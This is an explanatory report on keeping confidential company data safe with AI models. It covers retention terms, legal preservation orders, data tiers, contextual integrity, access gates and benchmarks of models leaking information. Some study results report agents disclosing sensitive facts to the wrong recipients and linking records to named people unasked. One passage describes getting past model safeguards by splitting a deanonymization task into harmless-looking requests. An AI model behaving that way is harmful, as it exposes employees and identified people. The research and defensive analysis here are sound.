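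A provider that promises not to train on users' text may still let people read it. Google's reviewers read some personal Gemini chats, and the company asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Business customers get more protection, but human review isn't always ruled out. Microsoft staff may analyse prompts to models in its Azure cloud for signs of abuse, although customers with a managed account can apply to change this monitoring.

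Retention varies even more. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists its retention periods by plan, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers its commercial services. On separate pages, OpenAI and Anthropic also describe zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

| Provider | Service | Usual retention of prompts and answers |
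|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Google | Personal Gemini | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | As the customer's administrator decides, then up to 30 days |
| Google | Gemini app in Workspace | 3, 18 or 36 months, as the administrator decides, or 72 hours with history off |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, and longer for some features |
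| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | API with zero retention | None for eligible features |
| Anthropic | API with zero retention | None, except to comply with law or combat misuse |

Companies should take these retention periods from the provider's own current page. The tianpan.co essay, for example, lists seven days for Anthropic's API logs, but Anthropic lists 30.

The region in a contract may cover only storage. For customers who choose the United States or Europe, OpenAI stores content and runs its models in that region. For customers who choose the United Kingdom, Japan or Canada, OpenAI stores content in that country but may process and temporarily hold the text elsewhere. This difference matters for the legal rules on transferring data abroad.

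Providers' subcontractors also handle the text. Cloudflare, for example, decrypts requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses, and does so within the chosen region. For Anthropic's Claude models, the responsible company depends on where the customer bought access. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but names Amazon for Claude in Amazon Bedrock. Two teams using the same model through different clouds may therefore need separate entries in their company's rules. Any outside DLP gateway or monitoring service the customer uses also receives the prompt.

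### Exceptions to zero retention

Zero retention applies to individual features rather than a whole account. OpenAI must approve the customer for it, and the approval covers ordinary requests to a model but not, for example, uploaded files or vector stores, which are searchable indexes of documents from which an assistant can fetch passages. If the company puts the closure memo into a vector store, OpenAI keeps the index until the company deletes it and for 30 days after that, whatever the account's retention setting. An outside tool connected to the model has its own retention terms.

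Some records remain even where zero retention applies. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check traffic for misuse. OpenAI retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger exception. *Covered Models* lists its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and sets a minimum retention of 30 days for them on every platform. A company that opens a workspace to these models gives up zero retention there but keeps it in its other workspaces. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic retains the text because some attacks only show up across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. By default no Anthropic employee can read the retained text, but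 a small group of approved reviewers can if software flags it.

These terms usually made a company choose between the strongest Claude models and zero retention, which many banks and other regulated firms found hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's response in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a signal indicating the type of activity. Anthropic then announced a similar arrangement, to arrive in phases from the autumn, and offered some customers zero retention on the Fable models until that arrangement is ready.

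OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for specific models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let staff read it. A handling rule that permits "OpenAI with zero retention" could therefore become outdated when a notice arrives, so someone at the customer company has to own the list of permitted destinations, just as someone owns each document.

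### Logs as new stores of classified data

Even if the provider keeps nothing, the company may still hold copies, because the assistant's application, the DLP gateway and engineers' error-tracing tools may all log prompts. Under the high-water mark rule, a prompt log that contains one passage of the closure memo is restricted. Engineers who open that log to fix a fault can read about the closure even if they are not on the memo's access list.

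The new monitoring arrangements add to this store. Anthropic's system can keep a rolling window of a customer's traffic in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Regulated firms asked for this because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The company controls the log but must also decide who on its security team may read a flagged conversation about the closure. It could record only the time, the user and the labels of the files involved, but it would then know less when investigating an incident.

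A provider's logs are also subject to legal demands that the customer can't refuse. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and it and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, *Order*, 2025).

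OpenAI said the preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as the ordinary API. It said the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic with zero retention, which left nothing stored to preserve. OpenAI had made Team and Enterprise customers the same promise about training, but it had to keep Team customers' deleted conversations.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers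 named. Normal deletion resumed for most users, but a conversation that an American user deleted in the summer of 2025 may still exist.

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order giving the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed. The sample left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Personal accounts that employees had used for work were not exempt. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied after masking personal and other private information. Such masking could still leave business secrets in the text, such as a paraphrase of the closure plan.

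In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported in November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the case without a trial.

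### An approved destination and a marked document

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* adds that the files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and that the uploads triggered security alerts and a review at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

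CISA has confirmed part of this. The agency said in a statement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception, and that it blocks ChatGPT by default. The account of the marked files comes from officials who spoke to Politico. In February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked CISA whether the report was accurate and requested a list of the uploaded documents. In a June letter, Grassley (2026) still called the matter "allegations".

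Even the confirmed part shows why a company needs to approve tiers and destinations together. The exception allowed a person to use ChatGPT. Unless it also stated which documents could go there, it left unclear whether the marked files could. Nobody could tell from the marking alone either, because the department had an approved destination for sensitive text. IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* describes DHSChat, an internal assistant designed to keep such inputs on government networks. The same contracting file might have been acceptable in DHSChat but a breach in public ChatGPT.

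### Four tiers and four destinations

The company in the closure example could match its tiers to destinations as follows. The enterprise account is with the supplier that already hosts the company's files. The self-hosted model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, so the company can run it on its own servers.

| Tier | Personal account | Enterprise account | API with zero retention | Self-hosted model |
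|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Internal | Warn and offer the enterprise account | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Confidential | Block | Allow and log | Allow and log | Allow and log |
| Restricted | Block | Block | Allow for uses that the owner has approved | Allow for the document's named readers, with a restricted log |

Three of these cells are open to dispute.

When someone sends internal data to a personal account, a warning is generally better than a block. A leak of internal data does only slight damage, and blocking would bring many false alarms because much internal text looks like any other office writing. A warning is less disruptive and points people to a better destination. The case for blocking is that the provider may train on the text and nobody at the company can delete it. Blocking becomes more reasonable when a file carries an internal label,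 because the software doesn't have to guess.

**Confidential data in an enterprise account.** Retention, which can run to 18 months or more, is less of a concern when the supplier already stores the company's confidential documents, because a prompt that quotes one only gives the supplier another copy. The administrator can also shorten the retention period. This argument doesn't apply to a supplier that holds none of the company's files. The exact plan is also worth checking, because the preservation order affected one provider's "business" plans differently.

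An owner could defend a complete ban on sending restricted data to an API with zero retention, because the provider's computers still have to process readable text and the customer relies on a contract that it can't easily verify. But zero retention removes the 30-day log that would otherwise hold the closure memo in the weeks before the announcement, when it is most sensitive. The company could allow particular uses, much as PayPal sets policy by use case, and limit each one to eligible features and a named model, with outside tools switched off. An employee could then use an approved application to check the memo's severance figures, but could not paste the memo into an unapproved program that uses the same API.

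Blocking restricted data in the enterprise account also prevents the company's assistant, if it runs there, from using the memo to tell the manager which team members the closure affects. The company would have to send the manager's question to one of the two destinations on the right or have a person answer it.

Software that enforces the tiers needs to identify the type of account as well as the site, because personal and enterprise ChatGPT accounts share a web address. Microsoft's *Block sensitive data going to sanctioned AI apps* recommends encrypting labelled files, even when the organisation has approved the application, because other companies' AI applications cannot decrypt them.

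For some categories of data, contract requirements override the table. Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a hospital needs a business associate agreement, a contract on the protection of patient data, before a provider may handle patient records on its behalf. Such an agreement may cover only part of a product. Google's can cover Gemini in Workspace but excludes Gemini in Chrome and the document research tool Gemini Notebook. OpenAI's excludes web search with live internet access. An enterprise account could therefore be acceptable for patient records only while live web search is off.

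The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires written agreements with service providers that handle card data. It also forbids merchants from storing a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. If a customer types that code into a customer-service assistant and the merchant's own servers log the chat, the merchant could break the rule no matter which model answered. The tianpan.co essay goes further and bars raw card data from every outside model, regardless of contract.

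## Can a tier decide who should receive the information?

Under the company's scheme, the sentence "The plant closes on 14 March, with the loss of 40 jobs" is restricted, whoever reads it. The chief operating officer may properly send it to the lawyer of the works council, an elected employee body that employers in many European countries must consult before mass layoffs. If a purchasing manager emails the same sentence to a supplier, that is a leak. The supplier may stop the plant's credit, and the 40 employees may hear the news from a delivery driver. Both messages have the same tier, so the tier alone can't determine who should receive the information.

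### The five parameters of an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for this difference. Under this theory, an information flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Her paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) uses the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people are not keeping anything secret.

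Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. Social life divides into contexts such as health care, education and the workplace, each with its own purposes and its own norms about who may tell what to whom. Some norms are laws and others are habits. For example, colleagues don't usually ask each other what they earn, but the tax authority requires them to report it. Nissenbaum denies that the taxpayer has traded away any privacy, because the context calls for this flow.

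A full description of a flow has five parameters. The two messages about the plant compare like this:

| Parameter | Message to the works council's lawyer | Email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The 40 employees | The 40 employees |
| Sender | The chief operating officer, for the employer | The purchasing manager, for a customer |
| Recipient | A lawyer acting for the employees | A company that sells to the plant |
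| Information type | Closing date and job losses | Closing date and job losses |
| Transmission principle (the conditions on the flow) | In confidence, for the consultation | None agreed |

Nissenbaum holds that nobody can judge a flow without knowing all five, because a change in one can turn a proper flow into a breach. Court records are one of her examples. Reading them once required a visit to the courthouse and now takes only a search engine, although people who defend putting them online argue that they were always public. The role a person is acting in also matters. If the works council's lawyer also advises the supplier and uses the closing date there, the flow is improper because the same person is receiving the date in a different role.

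A tier reflects the type of information and, at one remove, the subject, but it leaves out the sender, the recipient and the conditions.

Contextual integrity has its own gaps when a company applies it. The theory covers personal information, and a closing date is not about any person. Researchers who test company assistants have extended it to budgets and negotiating positions, which is reasonable because workplaces have norms about those too. The theory also doesn't supply the norms. It can distinguish telling the plant's bank from telling the works council, but somebody at the company has to decide whether the bank may know.

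### Need-to-know, and who applies it

A security manager would object that nobody meant the tier to determine who receives information. Organisations have always combined it with need-to-know, the rule that people may see information only if their work requires it. The closure memo is restricted, which on this view determines only how carefully to guard it. The memo also has an access-control list, which records the people or roles that may receive it.

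The objection is right about documents, and an assistant can preserve the combination when it answers the person who asked. The company sets its search system to fetch only files that this person may open, so an employee who is not on the memo's list gets an answer that doesn't draw on the memo.

The combination fails when the assistant writes to someone else. Suppose the purchasing manager is on the memo's list and asks the assistant to tell a steel supplier that the April order will be smaller, and why. The software correctly confirms that the manager may read the memo and fetches it. The closure is the best explanation for the smaller order, so it may end up in the draft. Without the assistant, the manager would have read the memo, written the email and left the closure out. The access-control list never covered that step because the company relied on the manager's discretion, which the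 model's discretion now replaces unless the manager reads the draft carefully before sending it.

### A gate that never reads the request

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, argue that a language model should not make access decisions at all. They place a gate, a small program with fixed rules, between the assistant and the document store. A person or body that answers for the policy writes the rules in advance. For each document the gate checks three things, and refuses if any of them fails:

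1. The requester has an active role that is valid in the present context. A doctor acting as an administrator does not count as a doctor.
2. The role is on the document's access-control list.
3. If the document's tier requires it, the requester has an assignment to the person the document is about, as a nurse has to her own patients.

Rewording a request can't get a blocked record through the gate, because the gate doesn't check the wording. The model receives only what passes the gate, so it can't reveal a blocked record.

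The test setting was an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which makes 2,520 pairs of a person and a document. The policy permitted access in 259 of them. In another 367 pairs, the person's role was on the list but the person had no assignment to the patient or employee concerned. The third check, need-to-know, blocked these pairs. A gate that checked only roles would have allowed 626 pairs, 59% of them wrongly.

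The gate's decisions matched the policy in all 2,520 cases when the labels were written by hand. Because those labels defined the policy, this result shows only that the program had no bugs.

### Models as labellers of documents

Few companies can have experts write an access-control list for every file. An alternative is to have a model write the lists once, in advance. Thornton and colleagues tested this with six models, one of them in two settings. Each model read every document and assigned it a tier and a list of permitted roles, and the same gate then applied those labels. They repeated the labelling five times with identical instructions.

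| Model | Tier correct | List correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking off | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
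| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models chose the tier fairly well and the list much less reliably. Every wrongly released document came from an error in the list. Thornton and colleagues attribute the difference to what a document contains. A lab report shows that it is clinical, but not whether this clinic lets its billing staff read lab reports, because that decision is recorded elsewhere.

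The tier scores are less impressive than they look because the models' input included each document's type, such as "prescription" or "salary letter", and 19 of the 21 types occurred at only one tier. Someone who knew the policy could have classified 100 of the 105 documents (95%) correctly with a table that gave each type its most common tier. Most of the models' errors were on records that mixed clinical and financial details.

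The list scores look worse than the decisions that resulted, because a list counted as correct only if every role matched, while an extra role changes a decision only when somebody in that role also has an assignment. GPT-5.4 got 23% of the lists right but released only nine documents wrongly. It also refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests, which would make it useless in a clinic. Sonnet 5 was too permissive. Under its labels, the gate would have released 289 documents, 64 of which (22%) should have stayed closed. If a company lets a model write its lists, changing the model also changes the company's policy.

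Relabelling the same documents changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions. This result doesn't depend on whether the hand-written labels were right, since it compares each model only with itself. With Opus 4.8, the number of wrongly released documents ranged from 34 to 57, depending on which run the clinic kept. A majority vote over the five runs gave 33 for Opus, only one fewer than its best run, and 66 for Sonnet 5, more than any of its single runs. Some of the gap between the two companies' models may come from their settings, because Thornton and colleagues turned off random sampling in OpenAI's models where they could but ran Anthropic's at the default.

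In a separate test without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures of health information taken from real court cases under HIPAA. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the court-based answer in 87.8% of cases. But only 20 of the disclosures were unlawful, and it approved 11 of those. With so few cases, the true share of unlawful disclosures it would approve could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, and even a third would be too high for a model that decides alone.

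The clinic test is limited because its documents are synthetic and come from one kind of organisation, and each label covers a whole document. A single annotator wrote the policy, so another expert might have chosen some of the lists marked wrong. The instructions gave the models only general guidance, such as sending financial records to billing staff. A model given the clinic's full rules might do much better, but someone would first have to write those rules, which is most of the work the model was meant to save.

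### When the assistant writes to somebody else

The gate controls what reaches the assistant, but not what goes into the email to the steel supplier, who is not allowed to see everything the manager can. Several groups have tested how well models make that judgement on their own.

The early tests drew directly on contextual integrity. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes two of them. ConfAIde presents scenarios in four stages of increasing difficulty, adding people, their motives and finally whole meetings. It exposed persistent weaknesses in models' social reasoning. PrivacyLens compares a model's answers about whether a disclosure is acceptable with its actions as an agent. It found a wide gap between the two, with models breaking norms in emails they wrote even though they could name those norms when asked.

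*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to office work. It contains 125 tasks in which an employee asks an agent to find information in simulated emails, chats and meeting notes and send it to somebody. The messages go up to a superior, down to staff, sideways to a peer, diagonally to another part of the organisation, or outside it. Each task normally includes four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. A violation occurs when the agent discloses at least one of the sensitive facts.

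| Model | Tasks with a violation | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations of the nine models tested, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Fu and colleagues found that more useful agents tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40 between the needed facts conveyed and the sensitive facts leaked. That correlation would account for only about 16% of the variation in leakage. GPT-4.1 conveyed as much as Grok-3 with half the violations, so a company can get a useful assistant without accepting Grok-3's violation rate.

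Messages to superiors leaked significantly more than messages to staff, and messages to outsiders generally leaked less than those inside the company. GPT-5 had a violation in 36% of tasks that involved writing to a superior and 17% of those that involved writing to an outsider. The models seem to have learned roughly that outsiders should be told less, but they are worse at judging which colleague may be told what. For the closure memo, a message to another manager is therefore riskier than one might expect, and a message to the supplier still carries some risk.

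The user's request also affects how much an agent leaks. GPT-5 leaked more when the instruction stressed that the task was important and that the agent should be thorough. When the user also listed the files to consult, the violation rate nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed fewer of the needed facts. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes avoid leaking a secret because they overlook it in a long document.

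The tasks are synthetic, and another model, GPT-5.2, scored the results, agreeing with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. The newest agent tested, GPT-5, is over a year old, so the agents' percentages are a poor guide to current products.

Nobody had told these agents exactly what each recipient could know, so vague norms could explain their failures. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) avoided this problem by putting explicit rules in the prompt. In its fictional company of 45,233 employees, employees could see their own data, and otherwise only their supervisor and the personnel department could see it. The prompt also included the records of the employee in question and five others, so the model only had to apply the rules and either copy out a value or refuse.

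Grok-2, the best of seven models, handled 95.5% of permitted requests correctly but only 65.5% of forbidden ones. Llama 3.3 handled 97.5% of permitted requests correctly but refused only 24.1% of forbidden ones, which suggests that it mostly ignored the rules and answered everyone. When users lied about who they were, no model was right much more than half the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones follow written rules better. However, the failure with false identities is partly a design fault, because a system should verify identity through a login, which requires no judgement, rather than through the prompt.

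### Training a model to reason about context

The easiest improvement is to add an instruction to the prompt. In CI-Work, telling GPT-5 to work through the sender, the recipient and whether each fact was appropriate to share before writing cut its violation rate from 27.8% to 22.1%, but also cut the share of needed facts it conveyed from 93% to 85%. A similar check in Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* had a larger effect on OpenAI's o3, whose leak rate on PrivacyLens fell from 17.4% to 7.3% in tasks with two tools, though only from 22.6% to 16.4% with three. *1-2-3 Check*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, split the judgement among several models, with one extracting the facts and another classifying them, and reduced leaks on ConfAIde by 36%.

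Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, changed the model itself. They generated about 700 short tasks, each with a set *A* of keywords that the answer needs and a set *D* that it should leave out. The model reasons about the context, writes an answer and receives a reward:

reward = (share of *A* in the answer) − (share of *D* in the answer).

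An answer scores 1 if it includes everything needed and nothing restricted, and silence scores 0, so the model can't do well just by refusing. On the held-out tasks, the share of a small Mistral model's answers that were both complete and free of restricted keywords rose from 24.5% to 73.4%. The training also helped on PrivacyLens, which it had not used. There, the share of the Mistral model's helpful answers that leaked information fell from 52.1% to 29.6%, while the prompt alone reduced it only to 46.6%.

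Like a DLP keyword rule, this reward misses paraphrases. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) replaced the keywords with human judgement. They collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people, who read pairs of messages written by an agent, marked which ones leaked or left out something important, and explained why. During training, a second model was given these explanations and scored new answers.

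| Model | Leaks | Leaves out something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, untrained | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| The same, trained on keywords | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| The same, trained on human judgements | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with a privacy prompt | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

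Training on human judgements halved the small model's leaks without making it withhold more. Keyword training also reduced leaks, but partly by making the model leave out useful facts. A stronger model with a better prompt did best in the study, and it still leaked in one in seven scenarios. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which models had leaked before, so leak rates in everyday use should be lower.

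Their data also show a limit to what training can achieve. Two people who read the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked information. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but some is honest disagreement about norms, and a model can't satisfy both sides. A company can settle such disagreements for its own documents by making a rule. The model then no longer has to predict what people in general find acceptable, and the problem becomes closer to the one the gate solves.

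### A fixed gate or a better judge

Thornton and colleagues would keep the decision away from the model entirely, and the evidence on consistency supports them. A rule that gives different answers to the same question is hard to audit, and harder to defend to an employee whose file was disclosed. Models are also inconsistent outside clinical settings. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes a study of assistants with long-term memory in which GPT-5 disclosed different personal details each time it ran an identical prompt. Across 40 tasks, it inappropriately disclosed 9.6% of the details tested, and 25.1% when each prompt ran five times. An average leak rate from a single run therefore understates what a user would see after repeating a prompt, deliberately or not.

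The case against relying on a gate is that access rules apply to whole documents, while assistants work with individual facts. Fazlija and colleagues note that one personnel file can hold both public job descriptions and private performance reviews. A gate has to release the whole file or none of it, and a model may also infer a withheld fact from several permitted ones. They want models to respect access rules as a supplement to ordinary controls. *PrivAct* (2026) goes further, arguing for building the judgement into the model because outside controls often need tailoring to each scenario and give attackers more to attack. The results so far don't support depending on that judgement alone for a restricted document, because a leak rate of one in seven, or even one in fifty, is too high when a single email can start a strike.

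A gate also controls what enters the model's context, whereas the model's judgement controls what leaves it. In the supplier example, the gate fails only because it checks the manager's rights and not the supplier's. The company's software can check both and keep the memo out of the prompt, but only if it can identify the supplier as the message's recipient before the search begins. The manager can still add a reason by hand. A manager can also bypass the check by copying the assistant's private answer into an email.

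If the same rule applied to every tier, the assistant couldn't do much of its work. The supplier has no right to open the company's order history, which is internal, but the assistant can't write the email about the April order without a figure from it. The model has to pick out that figure and leave out the rest. AirGapAgent, another design that Lan's dissertation describes, has a separate model select the data the task needs and pass only that to a second model, which talks to the outsider. The second model can't leak data it never received, but the first can still select the wrong data.

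A sensible approach would match the method of checking recipients to the harm a mistake could do. For restricted documents, and for confidential ones sent outside the company, the gate should check every recipient against a list the owner has approved. For internal material, the model's judgement is good enough to use if the sender reads the draft. The tier would still determine which of the two methods applies.

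The recipient lists still take the most work. Thornton and colleagues propose that a model draft the descriptive labels and that an accountable person approve the list of recipients, but they have not tested this. Approval could become a formality if that person has thousands of lists to approve. The company could limit the work by starting with its restricted documents, which are usually few, and by splitting those that serve several audiences. For example, it could split the closure memo into one document with the date and reasons and another with the severance terms, so that the payroll provider receives only the severance terms.

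## What if harmless pieces add up to something sensitive?

Tiers and recipient lists both apply to one document or one fact at a time. The closure can also leak through prompts that never mention the memo and that nobody would think to restrict. Suppose three people at the company use its assistant within the same fortnight:

- A secretary books hotel rooms near the plant on 14 March for the chief operating officer, the head of personnel and an employment lawyer.
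- A property manager asks how much notice the company must give to end the lease on the plant's building.
- A payroll clerk asks what severance would cost for 40 employees with an average of 11 years' service.

Each prompt is internal and has an innocent explanation. Executives visit plants, property managers renegotiate rents, and payroll clerks estimate the cost of plans that never happen. But anyone who reads all three prompts and knows from the staff directory that the plant employs 40 people can work out most of the memo's contents.

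### Aggregation and inference

Aggregation happens when many low-tier items together reveal a higher-tier fact. Inference happens when someone deduces a fact that no item states. The closure example involves both, since the reader has to combine three prompts and none of them mentions a closure. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, separates the two by the number of responses needed. It uses "inference" for deducing a hidden fact from one response and "composition" for a disclosure that needs two or more. According to the survey, controls on individual steps address composition less than any other outcome.

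The high-water mark can't capture either. The highest tier among three internal prompts is internal, and it would still be internal with a thousand more. FIPS 199 lets managers raise a rating above the formula's result, but somebody first has to notice the problem. (China's data grading rules deal with some aggregation through volume thresholds.)

A little probability shows how weak clues build up. Suppose a reader starts with a 1% belief that the plant will close this year, and each prompt is eight times as likely to appear if a closure is planned as if it isn't. If the clues are otherwise independent, then after *n* prompts

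odds of closure = (1/99) × 8ⁿ.

One prompt raises the reader's belief from 1% to 7%, two raise it to 39%, and three raise it to 84%. The order makes no difference, so no single prompt is the sensitive one. DLP software would need a record of the first two prompts to detect that the third should be blocked.

### Classification by compilation

The US government's rule for this problem is in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential order on official secrets, which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* confirmed in August 2026 that the order still defines the rules. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the order's standard for secrecy and that the items don't reveal separately. In the closure example,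 that relationship is that all three prompts concern one event.

The order depends on human judgement. Only officials with authority to classify can make the decision, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would do. If they have significant doubt, they must leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level. The US Defense Department manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells these officials to write their compilation decisions into a guide, which other staff then apply, and to review the guide at least every five years. This suits a weapons programme that lasts for decades, but few companies would write a guide for a closure plan that may exist for only four months.

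Specialists have also disagreed about whether the practice makes sense. Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* against classifying a compilation when every item is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance, because an adversary could gather the same items. On Quist's "keystone" principle, a secret can't consist entirely of pieces that aren't secret, so officials should classify at least one piece. For example, if the titles of secret research projects together reveal a trend that needs protection, officials should classify the titles. Quist also argued that each unclassified item does zero damage, so the damage from any number of them adds up to zero.

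The arithmetic doesn't hold for the closure, where the harm comes from the connection between the prompts. Quist sets such cases of association aside and accepts that ordinary information can become secret through its link to other information. The argument about adversaries is also weaker for a company because internal prompts aren't public, but it still applies to anyone who can search all of them, such as an administrator with access to the assistant's logs.

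The keystone principle is still useful. If the company restricted the lease query, an ordinary reader would have two clues and be 39% confident instead of 84%. But the chief operating officer would have to foresee the query, and restricting leases at this plant alone would make the label itself a clue.

### What models can deduce from scattered clues

Connecting scattered clues used to take a skilled person hours, and that effort gave some protection. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of language models inferring personal attributes from text, found that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. Later studies have tested whether models can also name the person.

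*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, account handles and personal web addresses but keeping details such as employers and interests. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The success rate would probably be lower for users who guard their identity, since everyone in this sample had chosen to reveal theirs.

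In a second test, Lermen and colleagues had software match forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles, answering only when 99% of its matches would be right. An adapted version of an older statistical method found 0.1% of the matches. A search for profiles with similar meaning found 4.4%, and adding a model that reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. Most of the gain came from working out how the clues fit together, which a reader of the three closure prompts also has to do.

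*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with the method that first identified people in Netflix's anonymised film ratings. With the least data per person, agents identified 79.2% of people and the classical method identified 56.0%. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked records to a named individual without being asked to. An assistant could therefore work out the closure while helping somebody with a budget.

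Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists in December 2025. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI tools to link 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and judged 9 of their identifications correct, though they could check the matches only by hand. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests, which would also get past DLP that examines one prompt at a time.

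These studies are all about people, who leave many more public traces than an unannounced closure does. Their findings apply most directly to redaction, as in the case of the night shift's only welder.

### Assistants with a memory

Many assistants now store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the GPT-5 figures that Schneier quotes. The researchers generated 10 fictional people with about 147 personal details each, and gave the model all of a person's details along with a task, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. Each person had about 46 tasks. In a typical task, 7 details were necessary and 84 were inappropriate to share.

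A detail counts as leaked if the model reveals it in any task where it should have withheld it, so the total can only rise with use. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6%, the figure Schneier quotes, after 40. A reviewer who checked a single message would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. If every detail had a 9.6% chance of leaking in each run, five runs would have exposed about 40% of them instead of the actual 25.1%, so some details must leak much more often than others.

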